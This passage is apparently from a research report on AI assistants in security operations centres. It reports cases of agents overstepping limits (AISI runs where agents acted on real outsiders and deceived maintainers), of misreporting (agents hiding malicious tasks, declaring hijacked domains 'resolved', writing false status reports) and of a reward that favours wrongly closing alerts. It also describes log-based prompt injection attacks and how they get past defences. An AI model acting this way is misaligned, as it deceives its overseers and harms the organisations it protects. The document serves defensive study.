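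The most obvious reason both models might fail together is that they read the same text. A second model that receives all forty log records from FIN-22 also receives the planted sentence, while one that receives only the request has no more information than a rule checker. This is the main difficulty with the argument from context, because in a SOC the hostile text is part of the context.

A compromise is to give the second model only material that outsiders could not have written: the original task, the exact request, facts fetched from the organisation's own systems, and notes by staff. That would be enough to recognise the contractor. The material should exclude the assistant's explanation for its request, since the assistant may repeat the story about an "approved security test" in its own words. The staff notes need care too, because an analyst may have pasted a log entry into them.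 If the second model needs information from the raw evidence, it could receive it in a fixed format, as FIDES does with its variables.

A second copy of the same model has the same training and therefore the same weaknesses, and a different prompt may not change them much. A model from another developer is a better choice, though an attacker can practise against two commercial models almost as easily as against one. The other model may also be worse at resisting attacks, since Gray Swan found very large differences between models.

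Adding reviewers has the same limits. Three models that vote on a request provide little extra protection if all three have processed the same forged record. A reviewer should have no tools and return only a verdict from a fixed list, so that an attacker who misleads it gains only one wrong verdict.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on these questions in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends both second models and human approval, and gives quite specific guidance on when to use them.

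It advises organisations to apply least privilege, to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and to check the agent's identity and authority again for every request. Organisations should also prevent agents from changing their own privileges. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the insider could not have deleted the logs directly. Security engineers call a trusted program misused in this way a confused deputy.

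The agencies advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. They want prior approval for high-impact actions, and they list system resets, sending data out of the network, and deleting critical records as examples where an error would be serious. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. In a SOC, an analyst would have to approve every `send_report` call with an outside recipient. By contrast, in the runtime that Fatouros and colleagues designed for financial SOCs, the main agent chooses the review tier.

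They also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and requiring both that agreement and a person's approval before a high-stakes one. But they warn elsewhere that a single compromised agent can spread false information and exploit such consensus mechanisms. The recommendation therefore depends on how independent the agents are.

Organisations should classify each action by its likely impact and how easily they can reverse it, and prepare ways to roll a system back to a known good state. Until standards mature, the agencies want them to put reversibility and containment before efficiency.

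The strictest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this excludes most security operations work, since a SOC's logs record what staff do and its case notes describe the company's weaknesses. Yet the same agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. They do not say how to reconcile that guidance with the restriction to low-risk tasks. A cautious SOC could start with low-risk uses, as the agencies' advice on gradual deployment suggests, and extend the assistant's authority one type of action at a time.

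The document is a list of recommended practices, and the agencies cite no tests of how well human approval works.

### What an analyst should see before approving

An analyst can only judge a request with the right facts on screen, and the software should take those facts from somewhere other than the assistant. For the isolation of FIN-22, an approval screen could contain four items:

| Item | Example | Where the software gets it |
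|---|---|---|
| Exact request | `isolate_host`, machine FIN-22, under the current case number | The held request |
| Evidence | The connection to the suspicious address, with a link to the original record | EDR platform |
| Effect | One user goes offline, and the finance department closes its books tonight | Asset register and business calendar |
| Undo step | Release the machine from the EDR console | Prepared instructions for this tool |

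The assistant's explanation can appear below these items, labeled as the assistant's. An export needs a different screen that shows the analyst the full text, the attachments and every recipient, because nobody can reliably recall a sent message.

The approval should then apply to that request and no other. One way to ensure this is for the enforcement point to follow four steps:

1. It stores the request and computes a fingerprint of the operation, its arguments and any attached files.
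2. It records the analyst's decision together with the fingerprint, the analyst's name and an expiry time.
3. Just before the tool runs, it computes the fingerprint again and checks that the important facts still hold.
4. It marks the approval as used.

If the assistant changes the target from FIN-22 to DC-01 after the analyst clicks "approve", the fingerprints differ and the call fails. If someone has meanwhile moved FIN-22 into Tier 0, the third step detects the change. LEANGUARD's approvals work similarly.

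Looser approvals are easier to exploit. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that received broad access at startup and kept relying on that initial approval. After an attacker took over a scheduling component, the agent continued to call sensitive account functions, though each call should have required a new check.

A rule that looks precise can have the same flaw. Azure SRE Agent lets any user add an allow rule for a single conversation, so that an engineer who has already checked a command doesn't have to keep approving it. Microsoft's example is `kubectl apply -f deploy.yaml`, which changes a group of cloud programs to match a file. The rule covers the file's name, so if the contents change later in the conversation, the same command does something else and still runs without approval.

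### How many approvals a team can handle

Suppose an assistant works through 1,000 alerts a day, 5% of them lead to a request that needs a person, and each review takes three minutes. The daily load is:

1,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 150 minutes = 2.5 analyst-hours

This is less than a third of one eight-hour shift, so a SOC that processes 1,000 alerts a day could probably handle it. The review time depends mostly on the share of alerts that reach a person. A literal reading of the Australian advice on state-changing actions would require an analyst to approve every alert resolution. If the assistant resolved 80% of the alerts, these approvals would take 40 hours a day, or five full shifts, and the assistant would save little of the time it was meant to save.

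Requests can also arrive in bursts that an average doesn't show. In Microsoft's example, a fast phishing campaign reached 3,000 targeted users within 85 minutes. If each user caused one alert and 5% of the alerts needed approval, 150 requests would arrive in that time, and one analyst would need 7.5 hours to review them. Keeping up would take six analysts, and with only one, the last request would wait about six hours.

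The most concrete form of the speed objection concerns Microsoft's Project Perception. In *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Montenegro (2026) argues that Perception's value lies in autonomous action, and that Microsoft for now keeps a person in the loop for those actions.

Supporters of human review can reply that not every action needs approval beforehand. Isolating a workstation is easy to undo, so the SOC could let the assistant do it immediately and have the EDR platform release the machine after an hour unless an analyst confirms the isolation. A wrong decision would then mean an hour of lost work. This does not work for DC-01, where an hour's isolation could stop everyone from logging in, or for an outgoing report.

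Analysts could also approve related requests together. One decision might cover 40 workstations that received the same malicious file, with all 40 names in the approved request. This saves time only if the evidence is the same for each machine. An attacker would want to slip a healthy server into the list, and a rule that automatically removes servers from such groups would help prevent that.

### Approval out of habit

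People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop examining them. If one in 500 escalated requests were harmful, an analyst who reviewed 50 a day would see a harmful one about every ten days, and could approve everything without looking and still be right 99.8% of the time. The analyst would get almost no practice at refusing, which takes more effort than approving because it means explaining what is wrong.

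Attackers can make this worse by causing more escalations. Agent-Lock, for instance, escalates after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, so an attacker who provokes bursts of alerts could fill the queue with requests that look alike.

There is little published evidence on how SOC analysts respond to approval requests. Microsoft reports that red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, found approval prompts that were "ignored, or bypassed", and it concludes that a human in the loop is not a complete control. Better screens and fewer prompts may help when people ignore requests, but actions that never trigger a prompt need a different remedy.

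Research on AI-supported decisions suggests the same conclusion but does not settle the question. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which AI suggestions made decisions faster but could increase over-reliance. Delaying the suggestion so that people thought first reduced over-reliance but sometimes led them to ignore good advice. For its few high-impact requests, a SOC could ask the analyst to judge the evidence before showing them the assistant's recommendation.

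A security team could also measure how carefully its analysts approve requests. The enforcement point could occasionally insert a harmless test request that an attentive analyst should refuse, such as a request to isolate one machine when the linked evidence belongs to another. The share of these tests that analysts approve would directly estimate how much protection the approvals give. The software must never run a test request, even if an analyst approves it.

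### What analysts want from an assistant

Singh and colleagues give the best account of how analysts used a language model in a working SOC. They studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Three researchers classified the queries by task, subject and wording, and checked one another's work.

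Analysts mostly used the model to understand things and to write. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically pasted from an alert to find out what they did. Another 22% were requests for help with text, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% were requests for a verdict, and these came from just seven analysts.

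Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decisions themselves. This supports an approval screen that shows records from the EDR platform before the recommendation. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites other empirical studies in which practitioners consistently saw AI as an aid to people, not an autonomous worker.

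The study has limits as evidence about approval. Its GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so it could not propose actions for anyone to approve. The analysts were volunteers from one company and could not submit confidential data. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. The researchers did not measure whether the model's answers were correct or whether analysts worked faster or better with it.

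Analysts may also have changed their habits since then, as the models have become far more capable. In its *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian science agency that took part in the research, announces a follow-up with two years of data and an analysis of what analysts say about the tool. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined practitioners' discussions on Reddit in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, and still describe the empirical understanding of how people use these tools as limited.

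In the eSentire data, the median two-query conversation lasted two minutes and the median three-query conversation lasted five. The three-minute assumption therefore seems reasonable as a rough estimate for understanding one suspicious command, but an analyst who has to examine a whole case would need longer.

### Summaries that mislead the reviewer

An analyst who approves a request after reading only the assistant's summary is hardly an independent reviewer. If the sentence in the user-agent string has led the assistant to conclude that FIN-22's traffic was part of an approved test, the summary will probably say so without the odd wording that would have made the analyst suspicious. An honest error is also hard to spot, because a summary that attributes a connection to the wrong machine reads just as well as a correct one.

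Analysts react to mistakes they can recognise. Singh and colleagues found one analyst who stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, and two others who kept using it for months despite apparent errors. A misleading summary is more dangerous because the analyst has no sign that anything is wrong.

Much of this risk goes away if the approval screen takes its facts from the original systems, but the raw record can be hard to understand. It may contain a long encoded command, and the eSentire study suggests that many analysts would ask a language model what the command does. If they ask the assistant that proposed the isolation, they get the same misreading again. The SOC can avoid this with a separate model that receives only the command and has no tools. The command may still contain planted text, so the screen should show the original command beside the explanation, and an analyst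 who cannot reconcile the two should pass the request to a more experienced colleague.

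## Does hostile text in logs steer the assistant?

How much protection a SOC needs outside the model depends largely on how often hostile text, such as the sentence in FIN-22's user-agent string, steers the assistant. Developers report success rates as low as 0.2% for a single attempt, but they measured these on general tasks such as coding. On security data, researchers have found rates from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model.

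### A forensic assistant that hides evidence

The widest range comes from *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk Nakajima gave at Black Hat Asia 2026. Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested assistants for digital forensics, the collection of evidence from computers after a suspected break-in. Each assistant used Velociraptor, a tool that gathers evidence from many machines and can also run commands on them. In the test, the attacker already controlled a Windows machine and had planted text among its scheduled tasks. Nakajima asked the assistant to check those tasks and measured how often the text led it to hide the malicious task.

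He worded the request in four ways. Prompt A gave step-by-step instructions, listed warning signs such as odd file paths, and required an answer in JSON. Each later prompt was more casual, and in prompt D he asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. He ran each prompt 50 times on each of four models, for a total of 800 runs.

| Prompt | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
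|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (structured) | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| B (concise) | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| C (brief) | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| D (casual) | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

The analyst's wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. Averaged over the four models, the success rate rose from 3% with prompt A to about 76% with prompt C. Qwen3-235B never hid the evidence with prompt A and always did with prompts B and C. A SOC can set the wording in advance for alerts that start an assistant automatically, but an analyst who types a quick question during an incident will probably write a prompt closer to C or D.

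Nakajima concludes that strict structured output reduces the rate to "~0%" in all models. But in his table, gpt-oss-120B hid the evidence in 6 of 50 runs. The other three models had no failures in 50 runs each, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the format. Prompt A included instructions on what to look for, and its sample answer already had the "suspicious" field set to true, with reasons filled in. A model that relied on the sample would flag the machine regardless of the planted text. Nakajima reports no runs on a clean machine, so prompt A may also have caused false alarms.

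He demonstrated two other outcomes without measuring how often they occur. In one, the assistant accused a legitimate browser-update task of being malicious and invented reasons for it. In the other, it used Velociraptor to give the attacker more access, reach a second machine and send data out. He assumed in both cases that the assistant had administrator rights. Velociraptor's "investigator" role, which can collect the evidence but cannot run commands, stopped the harmful commands. It did not stop the hidden or misleading findings, because an assistant needs no special permission to write a false answer.

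### Verdicts, summaries and recommendations

A larger test casts more doubt on fixed formats as a remedy. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini artificial logs and asked for a verdict on each entry, a summary, or a recommended response. They planted text in 120 malicious entries per condition and compared four setups. One had no defence, and another marked each field as untrusted data. The other two kept those marks, and one added a filter for suspicious keywords while the other restricted the output to fixed options.

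Hostile text steered the assistant when it contained false claims of authority or imitated the structure of the log. Blunter commands to ignore previous instructions never changed a verdict, and text presented as encoded data had no effect on any task.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Fields marked | Keyword filter | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
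| Verdict | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Restricting the output helped with summaries, but for verdicts it did worse against false claims of authority than marking the fields alone (33% versus 15%). Chance would not easily explain a difference this large with 120 entries. The false claim can still sway the choice among the permitted answers, which include "benign".

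Summaries were the most vulnerable task, and their failures were hard to detect. Imitated structure succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, and none of those compromised summaries contained an explicit "benign" verdict. They left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so software that only looked for wrong verdicts would have missed them all.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, but old results can mislead in either direction. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. Blunt commands succeeded 92% of the time on undefended verdicts in the simulation, compared with 0% with the real model. A SOC therefore has to test the model it uses.

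Two smaller pieces of work describe similar failures. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* gives one example from each of three unnamed models. All three summaries gave the wrong source address, and one also identified the wrong workstation, which could send analysts to a healthy machine while the attack continued elsewhere. LevelBlue, which sells managed security services, reports no success rates.

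In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, Wilson altered exactly one item of evidence per trial. Altering one attacker-controlled field was enough to change a triage verdict, and the assistant's reasoning still read coherently. Wilson recommends watching for silently closed alerts first, because an analyst at least sees a needless escalation. The poster's abstract gives no rates.

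### What survives the trip through the SIEM

Most of these tests put the hostile text directly into the model's input. In a working SOC, software between the attacker and the model may truncate long fields, drop unexpected characters or never store the field. An attack that works in a laboratory could fail there because some of its text never reaches the model.

In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at DEF CON 34, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reached the agents built on top of it and changed what they did. This is the measurement a SOC most needs, because it would show which fields to keep away from the model. However, the published abstract does not name the fields or models or give success rates, so it shows little more than that he ran the test.

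Cleaning data before the model receives it appears to work in at least one related setting. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which planted monitoring data led agents that run IT systems to compromise those systems. A filter that took the data's structure into account blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter was much less effective, perhaps because forged authority can be phrased in so many ways. IT monitoring data may also be easier to clean than security logs, where strange text is often the evidence.

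### Tenet's demonstration

Tenet, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue agents, reported the highest attack success rate against a well-known commercial agent. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, three services that companies use to monitor and protect their software. The attack on the Cloudflare setup worked nine times out of ten, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

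In that setup, Cloudflare's firewall had correctly blocked and logged the attacker's request. When an analyst asked the agent to review the event, the agent redirected the company's web domain to the attacker and reported the problem as resolved. In the Datadog setup, the agent ran the attacker's code and gave away cloud credentials. In the Sentry setup, Sentry's own AI agent accepted a false fix and passed it to a coding agent, which treated it as trustworthy.

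Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that the setup followed Cloudflare's own recommendations, so the result doesn't depend on a careless customer. The finding still comes from laboratory research by a vendor with a product to sell. If "nine out of ten" means ten runs, the true rate could be between about 56% and nearly 100%. SecurityWeek names the agent but doesn't identify the underlying model or describe the agent's approval settings. The agent also had more freedom than many SOC assistants. SC Media describes users asking it to review and fix errors, whereas a triage agent that can only search and give a verdict could not have changed a domain.

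An external control that sends a person every change to a domain's address records would probably have stopped the takeover, provided the person compared the new address with the company's own. It would not have stopped the false "resolved" message.

Tenet's rate and the developers' much lower rates can both be correct. A benchmark averages over many scenarios, while Tenet chose a setup and developed an attack for it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark outside security operations, shows how much an average can hide. It tested three attacking models against each defending model, for 60 contests per scenario.

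| Scenario | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| memleak | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| paperaccept | 0.0% | 1.7% | 43.3% |
| smarthomejack | 0.0% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average of the three | 16.7% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Opus and Gemini have the same average, but Opus failed only in the first scenario, while Gemini failed mostly in the second. A SOC that chose between models by their averages could pick the one that fails on the SOC's kind of work.

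### False evidence that gives no orders

Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but an attacker can also plant a false fact. For example, a forged log entry stating that FIN-22 has already been cleaned could end the investigation. Ranking instructions by source, even perfectly, would not prevent this because the entry contains no instruction.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested such deceptions with 11 hacking puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden string on a website. Without traps, six models found 41% of the strings. The team then added false results, misleading hints and decoy pages without changing the correct solution, and retested the strongest models on puzzles they had already solved.

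Agents that still succeeded typically needed 20 more turns and about 2,000 more reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces). The traps had no effect on success for some combinations of model and puzzle, but turned every earlier success into a failure for others. The most damaging traps either tried to replace the agent's goal, much as prompt injection does, or led it into fruitless searches. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was affected most, and it was also the only model that hid evidence under Nakajima's structured prompt.

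The agents were solving puzzles and had not been warned about deception. Golinelli and colleagues expect that the results would change if the agents were warned or if an attacker adapted to them. For a SOC, the extra effort alone matters, because an assistant that wastes 20 turns on a decoy delays the response to a real intrusion.

### Mistakes nobody planted

Assistants also reach false conclusions when the logs contain no hostile text. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave assistants 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Each assistant had to search for its own evidence before closing or escalating an alert. The team compared five common designs, ranging from a single quick pass to several rounds of searching and self-review. Every design missed at least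 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

Empty searches caused many of the errors. When an assistant's searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the assistant searched in the wrong place. When one design reviewed its own work, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. This supports the argument that a reviewer should be separate from the assistant.

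Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, the second runs the searches, the third challenges the verdict without relying on the first agent's reasoning, and the fourth acts as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

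The test was easier than it appears from these figures, because two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA missed, and raised no false alarms. On most networks, failed web requests are often harmless, so this shortcut would not work there, and AIDA's error rate may not stay low either.

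Newer models judge alerts well when someone else has collected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98% of 100 alerts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o-mini. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. Deciding what to search for and when to stop seems to be harder for the models than interpreting what they are given.

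In a small live test, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, looked at the actions an assistant proposes. They fed 54 alerts from three simulated attacks to an open model with 14 billion parameters, which proposed 41 actions:

- Against password guessing, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
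- Against a malicious program, it proposed stopping a process once, but took the target from the wrong field.
- Against the misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

Nobody had steered the assistant towards the last two errors. One of the password-guessing alerts contained planted text, and the model still proposed the right action. A single alert is very weak evidence that it resists such text. Every action needed a person's approval, and none was carried out.

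In a separate test, the same model flagged only 50 of 200 hostile texts. The test measured detection, and a model can fail to flag an instruction without obeying it. But a SOC that used such a model as its only injection filter would let most hostile text through.

Ordinary errors also make the attack experiments harder to interpret. If an assistant would have closed 40% of genuine alerts anyway, an attack that appears to succeed 45% of the time may have changed very little. Separating the attack's effect from ordinary errors requires matching runs without the planted text, which Nakajima does not report. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, the blunt commands that never changed a verdict are a partial substitute, because they suggest that GPT-4o-mini rarely misjudged those logs on its own.

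### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

An assistant can also exceed its task without any instruction in the data to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this in July 2026 in hacking exercises that it ran 122 times on simulated networks with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

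| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

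The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

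These figures therefore cannot be used to predict how often a SOC assistant would exceed its task. A triage agent has a different job, and customers would normally leave the model's safeguards on. AISI also doesn't know whether the agents always understood that they were affecting the real world. But the faulty descriptions don't explain all of this behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the information needed to solve the exercise as intended.

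The incident is evidence against relying on training alone, because AISI had thought that models with alignment training did not need explicit limits. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries" and is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring to these exercises.

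### What would vindicate trust in the model

The reports on these log experiments do not list GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other late-2026 model. Supporters of the model can fairly object that much of the evidence against their view comes from models that SOCs have replaced or soon will, though opponents can reply that the developers' better figures come from other kinds of work.

None of these sources documents a confirmed case in which planted text misled the assistant in a working SOC. Nakajima cites malware that Check Point described in 2025, which contained text meant to make an AI tool report that it had found nothing. This shows that attackers are trying, but not that any succeeded. Confirmed cases may be missing because such attacks rarely work, or because nobody has a reason to recheck an alert that was wrongly closed with a coherent explanation.

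Each kind of experiment covers only part of the question. A single success in a demonstration like Tenet's proves that an attack is possible in one setup. A test with fixed planted text, like Nakajima's, lets researchers compare prompts and models, but it probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve. Tests without hostile text measure the errors that a SOC would have to accept even without an attack.

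To show that the model can be trusted, testers would have to connect a current model to a real SIEM and check its output for omissions as well as wrong verdicts. They would run every case with and without hostile text, which would include false facts as well as instructions, and let analysts ask questions in their own words. They would also let attackers adapt, and they would report a separate rate for each type of case because a good average can hide a weak spot.

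If about 3,000 independent runs produced no case in which the hostile text changed the outcome, the true rate would be below roughly 0.1% at 95% confidence. A SOC that received 50 alerts a day with planted text would then see at most about one successful attack every 20 days. Even AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts with no planted text, so a SOC with such a model would probably gain more from better investigations than from further defences against injection. However, an attacker would try for the rare success on the alert that mattered most, whereas ordinary errors occur on whichever alerts are difficult.

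Trusting the model to restrain itself would require a separate test. The testers could give the assistant an investigation it cannot finish within its permissions and leave a forbidden route open, as AISI did unintentionally. In every type of case, a trustworthy model would stop and report that it was stuck, even without a filter to block it.

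## Can permitted requests still do harm?

Suppose the assistant accepts the story about an approved security test and closes the alert on FIN-22. The enforcement point receives a valid alert number and a verdict from the permitted list, so it allows the call. The intruder keeps working on FIN-22, and no analyst is investigating.

Permitted-action harm is damage from a request or conclusion that breaks no policy rule. Supporters of fixed policy and supporters of judgement differ most on this point. A policy can limit what the assistant does without making its conclusions true. For example, the forensic assistants that hid evidence needed only permission to answer. Designers of policy systems accept this limit. Palumbo and colleagues, who built FORGE, say their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy itself permits.

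### Closing the wrong alert

People notice a wrongly isolated server within minutes because they can't log in, but a wrongly closed alert draws no complaints and, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may never get a second look. Security teams overlooked real alerts long before they had language models. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage, cites the breach of the American retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts that were lost among irrelevant ones.

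Assistants now close alerts in bulk. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails that staff report are false positives, and that its agent resolves these automatically. The agent's permission to manage alerts also allows it to close a genuine alert by mistake.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many attacks can disappear this way. He simulated a large company's network, based on what Google has published about its own, with 35 types of log and 26 types of attack. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then closed each alert or passed it to analysts. One attack often raises several alerts, so he also counted the attacks left with no alert.

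| Triage in one two-day run | False positives per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier software had found. These logs contained no planted text. Gemini 4 is much newer than the models in most experiments on log data, so the model's age does not explain the result, although Canale ran it at a low reasoning setting.

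Canale then added an attacker. Planted orders such as "classify as benign" caused Flash-Lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 none. Cover stories worked better. An attacking model wrote text for fields such as command lines and user-agent strings, received only the verdict, and tried again. Flash-Lite had already closed some attacks without any planted text. Of the rest, it closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, the first attempt succeeded 17% of the time, and three more attempts produced no further successes. One successful text claimed that an engineering team had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix, and another just gave a ticket number.

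Training can also push a model towards closing alerts. Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for each verdict: +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. If an alert is an attack with probability *p*, the expected rewards are:

closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

review: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the reward favors closing even when the model puts the chance of an attack at one in three. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen before. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale considers the reward a likely but unproven explanation for the increase. A SOC that judged its assistant mainly by how many alerts it cleared would create a similar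 incentive.

### A false report that broke no rule

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured what still gets through a nearly perfect policy. They wrote 13 artificial tasks and gave the model 12 tools. Five tools read material such as web pages, emails and database records. The other seven take actions such as sending an email, running a shell command or changing a control value on industrial equipment. The paper is aimed at industrial control, though most of the tools would suit any office.

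The team tested two openly available models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and with 7 billion parameters. Both are far smaller than the models behind commercial SOC assistants. Each model went through 156 attack runs per defence, with an instruction planted in something it had to read. The policies had three levels:

- **P1** lists the tools that a task may use.
- **P2** also checks the arguments, such as recipients and file paths. The team wrote a basic version and one hardened against tricks such as disguised addresses.
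- **P3** allows only the particular actions that the user's request calls for, and restricts where confidential data may go.

| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| P1 | 42% | 67% |
| P2, basic | 10% | 21% |
| P2, hardened | 9% | 22% |
| P3 | 1.3% (2 of 156) | 7.7% (12 of 156) |
| P3, marked text and a detector | 0% | 0% |

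Under P3 the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the policy stopped nearly all of these calls. Every attack that passed was in one task, `pressure_status`, in which the model had to write a status report. These requests used the right tool and wrote to a permitted place, but the content was false and no rule checked it.

The percentages are low because they are averaged over all 13 tasks, and the results for this task were much worse. With 156 runs spread evenly, each task had 12. The 7B model therefore falsified the report in all 12 runs, and the 1.5B model did so in two of its 12. The true counts may be higher, because the scoring recognised a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

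P3 succeeded on the other 12 tasks partly because its list of allowed actions was the same list that the team used to decide whether an action was authorised. No SOC can expect its policy to match its intentions so exactly. The kind of attack that remained is the more useful finding, and Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot remove it.

They regard this remaining harm as mild. On their severity scale of 0 to 10, a file write scores 3, a shell command 8 and a change to a control value 9, regardless of content. They accept that an operator might rate a false report higher. A SOC should do so, because a report that wrongly lists FIN-22 as clean could do more damage than most shell commands.

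The last row of the table supports the case for judgement. Here the harness also marked untrusted text, and a second copy of the same model looked for injections. Together, these measures stopped the false reports that P3 had let through. The 7B model still completed all its ordinary tasks, but the 1.5B model completed only 44%, compared with 71% under P3 alone. The attacks were fixed texts that did not adapt to the detector. No attack succeeded in the 12 runs of the one task that mattered, but the true success rate could still be up to about 22% at 95% confidence.

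### How far tighter rules can go

Supporters of policy reply that closing an alert is a request like any other, so rules can restrict it too. Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose only from a short list of responses, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and separate software writes the command. An attacker can then influence the choice of response and its target, but not the command. A SOC could similarly list the alert types that the assistant may close and leave the rest to analysts.

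A model limited to a short list of permitted actions can still choose the wrong one. Koutidis and colleagues' model chose to block an address instead of disabling a misused account, and they counted the error as contained because blocking was on the list. But if anyone had carried out the request, the intruder could have logged in again from another address.

The SOC can also require evidence the attacker could not have written, much as Agent-Lock checks the source of the evidence before a firewall block. To close the FIN-22 alert as an approved test, an assistant would have to cite an entry in the company's own register of tests.

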